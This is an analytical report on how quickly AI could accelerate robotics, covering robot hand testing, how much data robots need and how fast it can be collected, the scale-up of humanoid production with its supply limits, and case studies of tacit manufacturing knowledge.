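*Task2Hand* gives a rule for ordering tests to reject failing designs in less time. If a test takes time c and a fraction q of designs pass it, the average time per rejection is c/(1 − q). Tests with the lowest values should come first where the order can be changed. A one-minute check for colliding parts that rejects half of all designs takes two minutes per rejection, while a ten-hour training run that rejects 80% takes 12.5 hours. By the same reasoning, a physical prototype should come last.

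Binder adds that the first machines wouldn't have to be perfect. An AI operating them could report exactly what was going wrong and improve the next version while the earlier ones did useful work. He sees this as ordinary engineering that can happen while robots are being built up, which would take several years anyway.

Sceptics can answer that a simulator contains only the kinds of failure that somebody put into it. Fay and colleagues say the things their search left out include springiness, materials and types of actuator, which ARIA's teams are trying to change. *Bridging Language and Physics* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often produced physically invalid designs for continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like an elephant's trunk. The researchers had to add feedback from a simulator and from people.

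A general-purpose hand also has to pass many more tests than one that only turns objects, and each fix can break something that worked before. According to Deccan Herald, Brooks once told a student to picture a finished product as a sheet of graph paper. A doctoral thesis fills in one square, and the other squares are reliability, manufacturing and deployment.

Read set a goal at ARIA of transforming robotic manipulation within five years, using human researchers. If making and testing prototypes took a third of that time, as in the invented example, instant design would cut the total to about 1.7 years. If they took two thirds, the total would be about 3.3 years. Both rough estimates are compatible with the claim, but five years is an ambition, and a robot hand that worked in the laboratory would still have to be turned into a product.

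The number of physical test cycles needed probably differs between hands made from familiar parts and hands that need new materials. For familiar parts, the gorilla and the three-fingered hand suggest that a few cycles could be enough. For artificial muscles and skin, nobody knows how many it will take, because developers must first find a material that lasts. A developer in a hurry therefore has good reason to start with ordinary motors and accept a clumsier hand.

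## Measurements of how much data robots need and how fast it can be collected

Even good robot hands are useless without a control policy. Language models could learn from existing text, but robots have no comparable store of recorded movement to learn from, so developers have to make most of the recordings themselves. If robots need very many, even a brilliant AI researcher would have to wait for the data.

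### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a UC Berkeley roboticist who co-founded the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, made the best-known estimate of the shortage in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He took the text and images used to train large vision-language models and converted them into the time a person would need to read or view them all, which is about 100,000 years. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings, and a large group of people and robots had made it in a little under a year. At one year of data per year, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up. In hours, the gap is

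100,000 × 8,760 = 876 million hours.

Nobody knows whether a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a language model, or how to compare an hour of folding towels with an hour of reading. Goldberg's estimate of 100,000 years also assumes that recording never gets faster, an assumption that was out of date within three months. In November 2025, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that Generalist, a company that develops robot control models, had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding more than 10,000 a week. At that rate, about 520,000 hours a year, closing the gap would take roughly 1,700 years. However, Generalist's recordings come mostly from people wearing sensors, while Goldberg was counting video paired with a robot's own motion commands.

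Goldberg agrees that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and he doesn't expect it to take 100,000 years. He disputes only how soon it will happen. The Robot Report contrasts his view with those of Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who expect humanoids to perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years.

### What a fleet of robots would collect

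A large fleet of robots could close the data gap much faster. If N robots each record h hours a year, it would take 876 million ÷ (N × h) years.

| Robots | Recording per robot | Hours collected per year | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One shift, 2,000 hours a year | 20 million | 44 years |
| 10,000 | Without a break, 8,760 hours a year | 87.6 million | 10 years |
| 100,000 | One shift | 200 million | 4.4 years |
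| 100,000 | Without a break | 876 million | 1 year |

Robots have to stop for charging and repairs. If people teleoperated them, every hour of data would also cost an hour of wages. At the $30 an hour that Binder used for a human worker, 876 million hours would cost about $26 billion, not including the cost of the robots.

Every hour of data counts equally in the table, but robots learn less and less from repeated movements. Ambi's machines recorded 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages, or about seven seconds per package. The data is excellent for teaching robots to sort packages, but it doesn't cover tasks like buttoning a shirt. Most factory robots' movements are even more repetitive, and Goldberg notes that the robots' owners save little of the recorded data.

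*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much variety matters, using video of people's hands. It compared two ways of building up to the same 5,000-hour dataset, one starting with 100 hours covering 62 tasks and the other with 100 hours covering 2,288 tasks. In tests of the resulting robot policies against unfamiliar backgrounds, the series that started with 62 tasks and added new ones as it grew gained 4.7 percentage points more from each tenfold increase in hours. Since both series ended with the same data, the one with fewer initial tasks must have started from a lower score. A hundred thousand robots doing the same job would therefore close much less of the gap than the table suggests.

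The table also leaves out who would buy the robots. Companies won't deploy 100,000 general-purpose robots until the robots are useful, and the robots may not be useful until they have the data. Goldberg proposes starting with a narrow job, using conventional engineering to make the robot reliable enough to sell, and letting it collect data as it works. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour and a person helps remotely, which is good enough for a warehouse. *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robot software company Skild AI, expects whoever deploys robots first to win this way.

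The alternative is to pay for robots that only produce data. Google once had an "arm farm" of robots that practised around the clock, but Inference Magazine notes that the company closed it. China is trying the same thing on a larger scale. MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026) describes facilities where AgiBot puts robots through different scenarios, and training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei that coordinate data for start-ups. The recordings are hard to share because the robots have no common hardware or software standard, so ten companies with 10,000 robots each would not necessarily have as much usable data as one company with 100,000.

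### Recording people instead of robots

Developers find it much easier to record people. Some give them handheld grippers or wearable pincers that resemble a robot's, along with cameras and motion sensors. In *RDT2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected more than 10,000 hours of data with handheld grippers, and the electronics maker Xiaomi used more than 100,000 hours for its model Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Generalist's pincers are called "data hands", according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. The company says people work faster and more fluidly with them than through teleoperation, which has delays and lacks force feedback.

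Others film people's bare hands with head-mounted cameras and use software to estimate where the wrists and fingers are. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of this video. The Chinese retailer JD used more than 53,000 hours for *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), and the start-up Dyna Robotics used more than a million for its model DYNA-2 and wants to reach 10 million.

| Dataset | Date | Hours | Years if played without a break |
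|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's estimate | 2025 | about 8,760 | 1 |
| GEN-0, wearable devices | November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| RDT2, handheld grippers | February 2026 | over 10,000 | 1.1 |
| EgoScale, video of hands | February 2026 | 20,854 | 2.4 |
| GEN-1, wearable devices | April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, handheld grippers | July 2026 | over 100,000 | 11 |
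| JoyAI-RA 0.5, video of hands | August 2026 | over 53,000 | 6 |
| DYNA-2, video of hands | August 2026 | over 1 million | 114 |
| Open-HumanWAM, video of hands | November 2026 | 50,000 | 5.7 |

The amount of data recorded from robots has grown far less. JD added over 8,000 hours, Xiaomi added over 10,000, and *HumanScale* (2026) mentions a model trained on 20,000.

In 2025 Goldberg thought video of people was a poor substitute for robot data, because nobody could recover precise finger movements from it and he didn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Estimates of those movements are still imprecise, but they have proved good enough for a first stage of training, after which a smaller amount of robot data corrects the errors. Ma, Li and colleagues compared policies trained first on human video with policies trained first on robot recordings. Both then had the same further training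 on a simulated robot. In heavily altered scenes, the policies succeeded 27.6% of the time after starting with 5,000 hours of human video and 22.4% after starting with 5,000 hours of robot recordings. Even 1,000 hours of human video gave 25.9%. Human video probably did better because it shows hands doing many more things in many more places.

The human video also helped a physical two-armed robot. Ma, Li and colleagues gave the robot 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as folding a towel, then tested it with a different tablecloth or different lighting. A policy trained without the human video succeeded in one of 40 trials, and one first trained on 50,000 hours of it succeeded in 27.

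### Simulators and learned world models

Simulation requires no recording, and it already works well for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training. Handling objects is harder to simulate. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

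The GAUGE project compared three widely used simulators with measurements of real objects in 14 kinds of task. None was accurate on all 14 kinds, according to Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. Errors were largest for sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solid objects.

A world model is a neural network that learns from video to predict what will happen next, so nobody has to write down the physics. *DreamDojo* (2026) presents one trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video. It predicts nearly 11 frames a second, fast enough for a person to steer a robot live in the predicted video. But such predictions can look right and be physically wrong. GAUGE also tested six video generators, which often produced the right general type of motion but got the accelerations and transfer of momentum wrong. For now, world models are probably more useful for choosing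 between plans than for learning how hard to squeeze an object.

A rough simulation can still show a robot what to do. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a test in which the company gave its newest model a demonstration recorded entirely in a simulator. The model then did the task on a real robot, although it had never trained on simulated data. It had presumably learned enough about real contact from people's recordings to correct for what the simulator got wrong.

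### How performance grows with data

Several groups have measured what additional data buys. In most of the results, each tenfold increase in hours adds a roughly constant amount:

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

Topic Queue reports the widest range, which comes from Dyna's own tests. Dyna trained its model on four amounts of human video, added robot training, and averaged the results over 14 tasks.

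| Hours of human video | Average success on 14 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

The average gain is (53 − 20) ÷ 3 = 11 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, Dyna's target of 10 million hours would raise the success rate to about 64%. Going from 53% to 90% would take (90 − 53) ÷ 11 ≈ 3.4 tenfold increases, or about 2.3 billion hours, which is more than twice Goldberg's gap. But individual tasks don't improve so smoothly. The model never turned a key in a lockbox with 100,000 hours or less, but did it 90% of the time with a million. Dyna designed, ran and scored these tests, and had not released the model for others to check.

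Generalist's results are also self-reported. For GEN-0, it fitted a power law, L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where L is the error in predicting the next movement, D is the amount of data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). The law held only for large enough models. A model with one billion parameters stopped improving, while models with six or seven billion continued to improve.

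In April 2026 Generalist compared its next model, GEN-1, with GEN-0 on servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Average success was 19% without pretraining, 64% with GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. It also used reinforcement learning and better software for running the model, so the improvement can't all be due to its larger dataset.

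At NVIDIA, Zheng and colleagues found that a robot's average task score, which gives credit for partial completion, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. The error in predicting people's hand movements, L, fell with the amount of video, D, almost exactly according to L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D). The paper gives D in hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. Even then, the formula reaches zero at about three million hours, so the trend must flatten before that point, and straight-line projections for robots should come with the same warning.

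### What a very capable AI would change

People learn physical skills with far less than 876 million hours of experience. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 waking hours by age 20, roughly a ninth of what DYNA-2 trained on. Erdil's argument about the genome suggests that much better learning algorithms are possible, and an AI researcher might find them.

Better methods already substitute for a lot of data. When Ma, Li and colleagues converted four sources of human video to the same coordinate system, the success rate in heavily altered scenes rose from 18.0% to 26.4% with the same 1,000 hours of video. In their largest scaling experiment, 50,000 hours gave a 42.9% success rate, and each tenfold increase in video had added about 8 points. Their finished model reached 68.9%. It started from the same 50,000 hours but also had cameras on the robot's wrists, some extra human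 video to prepare the model for those cameras, and twice as much robot training. If the trend had continued, gaining those 26 points from data alone would have taken roughly 2,000 times as much video.

An AI could try many such changes on a computer. Zheng and colleagues found that the error in predicting people's hand movements closely tracked how well the real robot did, so a researcher could discard most bad ideas without testing them on a robot. Simulators can also help with this, as they did in SimEX, but a method that does better on a computer may not do better on a robot.

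The time needed for that final check depends on how reliable the robot already is and how long the task takes. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 350 trials of each version, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Distinguishing 99% from 99.5% takes about 4,700. GEN-1 packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, so 4,700 trials would take one robot about 20 hours, or ten robots about two hours, plus the time to reset the scene. If the task lasted an hour, 4,700 trials would take one robot 28 weeks, or a hundred robots two days. Hardware tests would slow an AI researcher down, but a moderately large fleet could keep the delay to days for most software improvements.

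### Whether general pretraining makes robot data unnecessary

Some developers think the data problem is nearly solved. Generalist's announcement of GEN-0, for example, includes the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". A stronger view is that models can learn most of what a robot needs from ordinary text, images and video, without special recordings of people's hands.

GPT-6 Astra's ability to control robots without demonstrations is the best evidence for the stronger version. With demonstrations in its prompt, it succeeded in 26.9% of trials on RoboDojo, while the model from Ma, Li and colleagues averaged 14.2% after training on 50,000 hours of human video and 3,500 robot demonstrations. The averages may weight the tasks differently, and Ma, Li and colleagues attribute much of their model's shortfall to its lack of memory and reasoning, which some of the tasks require.

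In *Motus2* (2026), by contrast, general video was no substitute for video of people's hands on tasks that need fingers, and robot data still added a lot. Three models had the same final training on a robot with fingered hands, then attempted each of five tasks, such as screwing in a light bulb, 20 times. A general video model failed every time. Training it on video of people's hands before the final training raised its success rate to 51%, and adding robot data to that earlier training raised it to 84%.

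Human recordings greatly reduce the amount of robot data needed. In simulated tests with unfamiliar backgrounds, Ma, Li and colleagues found that a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video did better with five robot demonstrations per task than a model without that training did with 50. Zheng and colleagues needed only four hours of robot data, alongside 50 hours of people doing matching tasks, to prepare their model for new skills. It could then fold a shirt with 88% success after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It failed if they left out either the matching human and robot data or the large video dataset they had also used to train it.

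GEN-1.5 needs even less data. After seeing one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, it succeeded in 59% of attempts at ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or a zip. That rose to 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. Generalist calls the skills learned from a single demonstration brittle.

So Goldberg's figure probably greatly overstates how many hours robots have to record. Developers still had to collect hundreds of thousands of hours from people, but recording people who already work with their hands every day is far easier than deploying a hundred thousand robots. It is less clear how much robot data dependable work requires. A developer could find out by setting a demanding standard, such as a week of varied housework with 99% success, and measuring how many robot-hours each new model needs to reach it. Published results so far cover much shorter tasks.

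## Production figures and past industrial mobilisations

Even if researchers had solved the problems of hands, control and data, and a company had designed a robot that could do most manual jobs, factories would still have to make it in large numbers. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how fast production could grow in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an April study for the research institute Epoch AI. They assumed that human engineers, managers and factory workers would run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that build more robots, which some faster forecasts include. Their figures are therefore closer to a minimum for a world with AGI, because people could still run the factories if AI were no better at it.

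### Output in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025, and how quickly output had been doubling.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 98 months (about 8 years) |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
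| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. In addition, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work, so past sales are a poor guide to demand for a robot that can. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable because companies use them for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers sell the cheapest quadrupeds for about $1,600.

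The humanoid trend has nevertheless roughly held since April. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold in a year. The market researcher Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. IDC, another market researcher, counted nearly 25,000, or 5.3 times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Counterpoint counted over 38,000 in the first nine months, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. Epoch's trend implies 64,000, four times the previous year's 16,000.

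The counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two other figures for the first half of the year: one research company put worldwide shipments at 19,100, while an industry alliance put those from Chinese manufacturers alone at over 30,000. 廖 (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000. Presumably they don't all count the same machines as humanoids.

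Nearly all of these robots are Chinese. Chinese manufacturers had about 85% of the market in 2025, according to a Barclays estimate in Chan (2026), *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale*. They had more than 97% in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000 humanoids in 2025, while the American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most. According to Counterpoint, AgiBot shipped about 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and Unitree shipped more than 7,000.

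### Who buys humanoids

Few of the new humanoids do factory work. Counterpoint found that entertainment, research, education and data collection took more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Another 19% went to jobs such as guiding visitors and helping in shops, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. So factories and warehouses worldwide received only about 4,000 of the 22,000 humanoids shipped in those six months. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places.

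Price is one obstacle. MERICS cites a calculation by the Chinese broker Guotai Securities that a humanoid replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year can cost at most 160,000 yuan if it has to pay for itself within two years. The average Chinese humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, says that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. That would lower the maximum price to 80,000 yuan, unless the robot made up the difference by working a second shift.

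Manufacturers can already make more humanoids than they can sell. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, told Chan that it had about 1,000 orders and could deliver 5,000 robots in 2026. Many of China's orders in 2025 came from state-owned enterprises, and MERICS notes that some local governments subsidise purchases. The Chinese government warned of a bubble in 2025.

Because demand for today's humanoids is weak, recent growth doesn't show how fast manufacturers could expand if every factory and building firm wanted robots at once. Demand for capable humanoids could still be strong.

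### Wars as a guide to sudden demand

Denain and Rivière estimated the effect of such a surge in demand by looking at products that governments suddenly needed in wartime. For each product, they calculated how many times larger output became each year before the shock and after it, then divided the second figure by the first to get the acceleration.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
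|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

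They settled on a range of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the cases they considered most comparable. This excludes the highest and lowest figures in the table. Excluding rubber is easy to justify, since the industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build even under wartime urgency. The reason for excluding drones is less clear, since drones are small flying robots and their manufacturers went from small workshops to making more than two million a year.

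The acceleration can be converted into a new doubling time. If output doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of m = 2^(12/T) each year. A shock that multiplies this by a gives a doubling time of

12 ÷ log₂(a × m) months.

For quadrupeds, the doubling time T is 10 months, so the annual growth factor m is about 2.3. An acceleration factor of 1.4 shortens the doubling time to about seven months, and a factor of 2.2 shortens it to about five, close to the study's range of 5 to 8 months. Denain and Rivière expect arms, drones and wheeled robots to reach doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

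They then imagined a surge in demand at the end of 2027. By then, they assumed, humanoid growth would have slowed to a doubling every nine months (m ≈ 2.52) and output would be about 200,000 a year. Three years of faster growth would give

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million a year at the low end, and

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million a year at the high end,

which they round to 10 to 30 million. The high end requires output to grow about 5.5-fold every year for three years, faster than any product in the table. At the rate of American tanks, the result would be about 18 million. At the drones' acceleration of 1.2, it would be a little over 5 million.

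Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, and no robot company has that power. But a robot that replaced a worker cheaply would attract far more money than any of these products did, and investors wouldn't expect demand to collapse as it did for tanks in 1945.

### Building the factories

Output can't rise far above its current trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if cost is not a constraint. Ten to twelve months is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but a company can convert an existing American car plant in six to ten months.

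They also estimated how much factory space it would take to make 10 million humanoids a year. They started from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where Agility Robotics hopes to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Assuming it reaches 60% of that target, it will make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, so 10 million would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these plants, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

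RoboFab actually makes only about 150 to 500 humanoids a year. At 500, the same calculation gives 1.4 billion square feet. The lower estimate is still reasonable, because car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, but it depends on humanoid factories becoming as productive as car factories. The staffing estimate depends on a similar assumption. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab. At that ratio of workers to floor space, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 workers.

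Tesla's switch from cars to humanoid robots at its Fremont plant in California is a test of how fast a conversion can go. In October 2025, Tesla was planning a production line for a million Optimus humanoids a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). It stopped making two car models at Fremont in early May 2026, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reported that it had removed their production lines and was installing the first ones for Optimus. On October 21, Tesla announced the first robots built to production standard, according to 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026). The time from the last of the discontinued cars to the first of these robots was less than six months, slightly faster than Epoch's range for conversions.

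Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that most of Tesla's million-a-year Optimus line is in place, but Elon Musk expects it to need at least another year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 robots a week. Parts of the design are still changing, especially the hands. In an earlier article, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026), Lambert relays a report that Tesla was making several hundred a week in August, up from a few dozen in the spring. Its suppliers were struggling to maintain quality at that volume, and Tesla was keeping most of the robots for testing and training.

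Musk plausibly attributes the delay to the lack of a supply chain. A company making an electric car can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but Optimus had no supply chain, he told investors, according to a transcript published by AllMind. Tesla has to develop the parts, the suppliers and the assembly line together, and a new line also depends on know-how that experienced workers may never have written down. At the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said he expected useful robots at scale around the last quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

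### The reducer limit

Most of a humanoid's parts are plentiful. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, so even a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints. Dividing a part's annual world production by the number each robot needs gives the number of robots it could supply, and the part with the lowest result sets the limit.

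Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid uses three kinds of reducer. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads, for example in the thighs. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and compact strain wave gears fit into wrists and fingers. The table's last column shows how much the supply of each part would have to grow for factories to make 10 million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year from current supply | Growth needed for 10 million |
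|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave gears | 12 million ÷ 12 = 1 million | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | about 7-fold |
| Servo motors | about 4.5 million | about 2-fold |

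The limit of 500,000 humanoids is about 30 times 2025 output. It assumes humanoid manufacturers get every reducer in the world, though other machines need them too. Increasing the supply of only planetary and cycloidal reducers would raise the limit to just a million, because strain wave gears would then run short. Several industries would therefore have to expand at once.

Robots with more dexterous hands would reach a supply limit sooner. Denain and Rivière say such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, in this case from 22 to 66. If the extra 44 were all strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 of them, and current supply would cover only about 210,000 robots. Even that may be optimistic, because finger joints need much smaller gears than most suppliers make. Simple grippers avoid this problem, and logistics and light manufacturing often don't need a full hand.

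The supply figures are also uncertain. 克雷西 (2026), in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！马斯克：全球没对手*, writes that a million Optimus robots would need 14 million strain wave gears, about six times what the world makes. That implies world output of about 2.3 million a year, enough for only about 170,000 robots, compared with Epoch's figure of 12 million gears. The article doesn't explain where its supply figure comes from.

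But reducers probably won't be a lasting obstacle. Their tolerances are in micrometres, a thousand times coarser than the nanometre tolerances of computer chips, and manufacturers don't need clean rooms to make them. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily and often work near their customers, so they can test and change parts quickly. Denain and Rivière expect existing plans to at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. With very strong demand, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

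### Epoch's ranges for the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière considered factories and parts together to estimate how many robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027.

| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
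| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million suggested by the wartime comparisons. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for parts, so they would have only about two years of rapid growth. Drone production could expand sooner because it depends less on specialised factories.

Even the plausible range is small compared with the billions of people who do physical work. Suppose factories made 10 million humanoids in 2031 and doubled their output every year after that. Their total output after n years would be 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) million, which would pass a billion in 2037, nearly ten years after the surge in demand began. If output instead quadrupled every year, as it has recently done from a tiny base, the total would pass a billion in 2035.

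## Case studies of manufacturing knowledge that is not written down

A new factory can take years to work as well as the one it copies, even when its engineers have the drawings and the right machines, because nobody has written down everything that makes the process work. Forecasts of millions of robots usually assume that new factories will catch up soon, but even an AI that had read every manual could face the same delay.

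Such know-how is called tacit knowledge. The idea comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, whose slogan *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) gives as "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), the sociologist Harry Collins defines it as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or at least do not, put into formulae, diagrams or instructions. The difference between "cannot" and "do not" matters a great deal for an AI. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins insists on separating relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

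Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could write down but hasn't. They may want to keep it secret, think it too obvious to mention, or not realise that it matters. An AI can ask for it, watch people use it, or rediscover it by experiment. If the people who knew it have died, the AI can only experiment.

Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. Chicago Reference gives the example of balancing on a bicycle, which people can do but can't describe. An AI doesn't need a description, because a control policy can learn from demonstrations or practice. But the AI needs a robot to practise on, unless engineers can find a machine that does the job another way.

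Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language or the habits that let a cyclist fit into traffic, belongs to a society. A factory has a smaller version of it. One operator knows that a press drifts on hot afternoons, a technician knows which alarm to ignore, and the plant runs well only because they work together. An AI would have to join that group for a while, or replace it and develop its own working habits.

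### The laser that needed a visit

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a powerful new gas laser, the TEA laser. It was a small machine, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the design reached seven British laboratories. He found no group that had built the laser from articles and internal reports alone, though several had tried. The groups that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or gained a member of its staff.

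In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one detail that the others had missed. The laser needs a sudden burst of current from a capacitor, a heavy component that stores electric charge. On a circuit diagram, the connection from the capacitor to the top electrode is just a line. People who worked from the diagram put the capacitor on the bench and ran a long lead up to the electrode. But a long lead has high inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, so the laser didn't work. Anyone who had seen a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

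Experts could also be wrong about which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to do this found it impossible. Another British group had filed the shape roughly from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the struggling group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Scientists also withheld some information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove they have done something but never enough for anyone else to do it.

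Western physicists struggled for about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once it is set ringing. A Moscow team had reported a quality factor (a number that is higher the more slowly the vibration dies away) of up to 400 million, but nobody in the West got above roughly 50 million in that time. The crystal hangs from a thread or wire, and a poor suspension drains its energy. In 1998 a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. The Glasgow team still failed, partly because the crystal he left behind was worse than he had thought. They passed 100 million in 1999, after he had come back for another week. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, since Western physicists also had little contact with the Russians and some doubted their results.

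### Nuclear weapons and Fogbank

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them back would have to copy part of the technology and reinvent the rest.

The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises evidence from countries that tried to copy the first American atomic bomb design. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the bomb, its measurements and a detailed description. Soviet designers set out to copy it, and Stalin gave the work top priority. They took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked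 on the original bomb.

Much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so nobody can say how much of the four years was due to missing skills. The British case is clearer evidence of knowledge that only a group holds. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, grew to several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The few scientists who returned to Britain could hardly have known everything those people knew.

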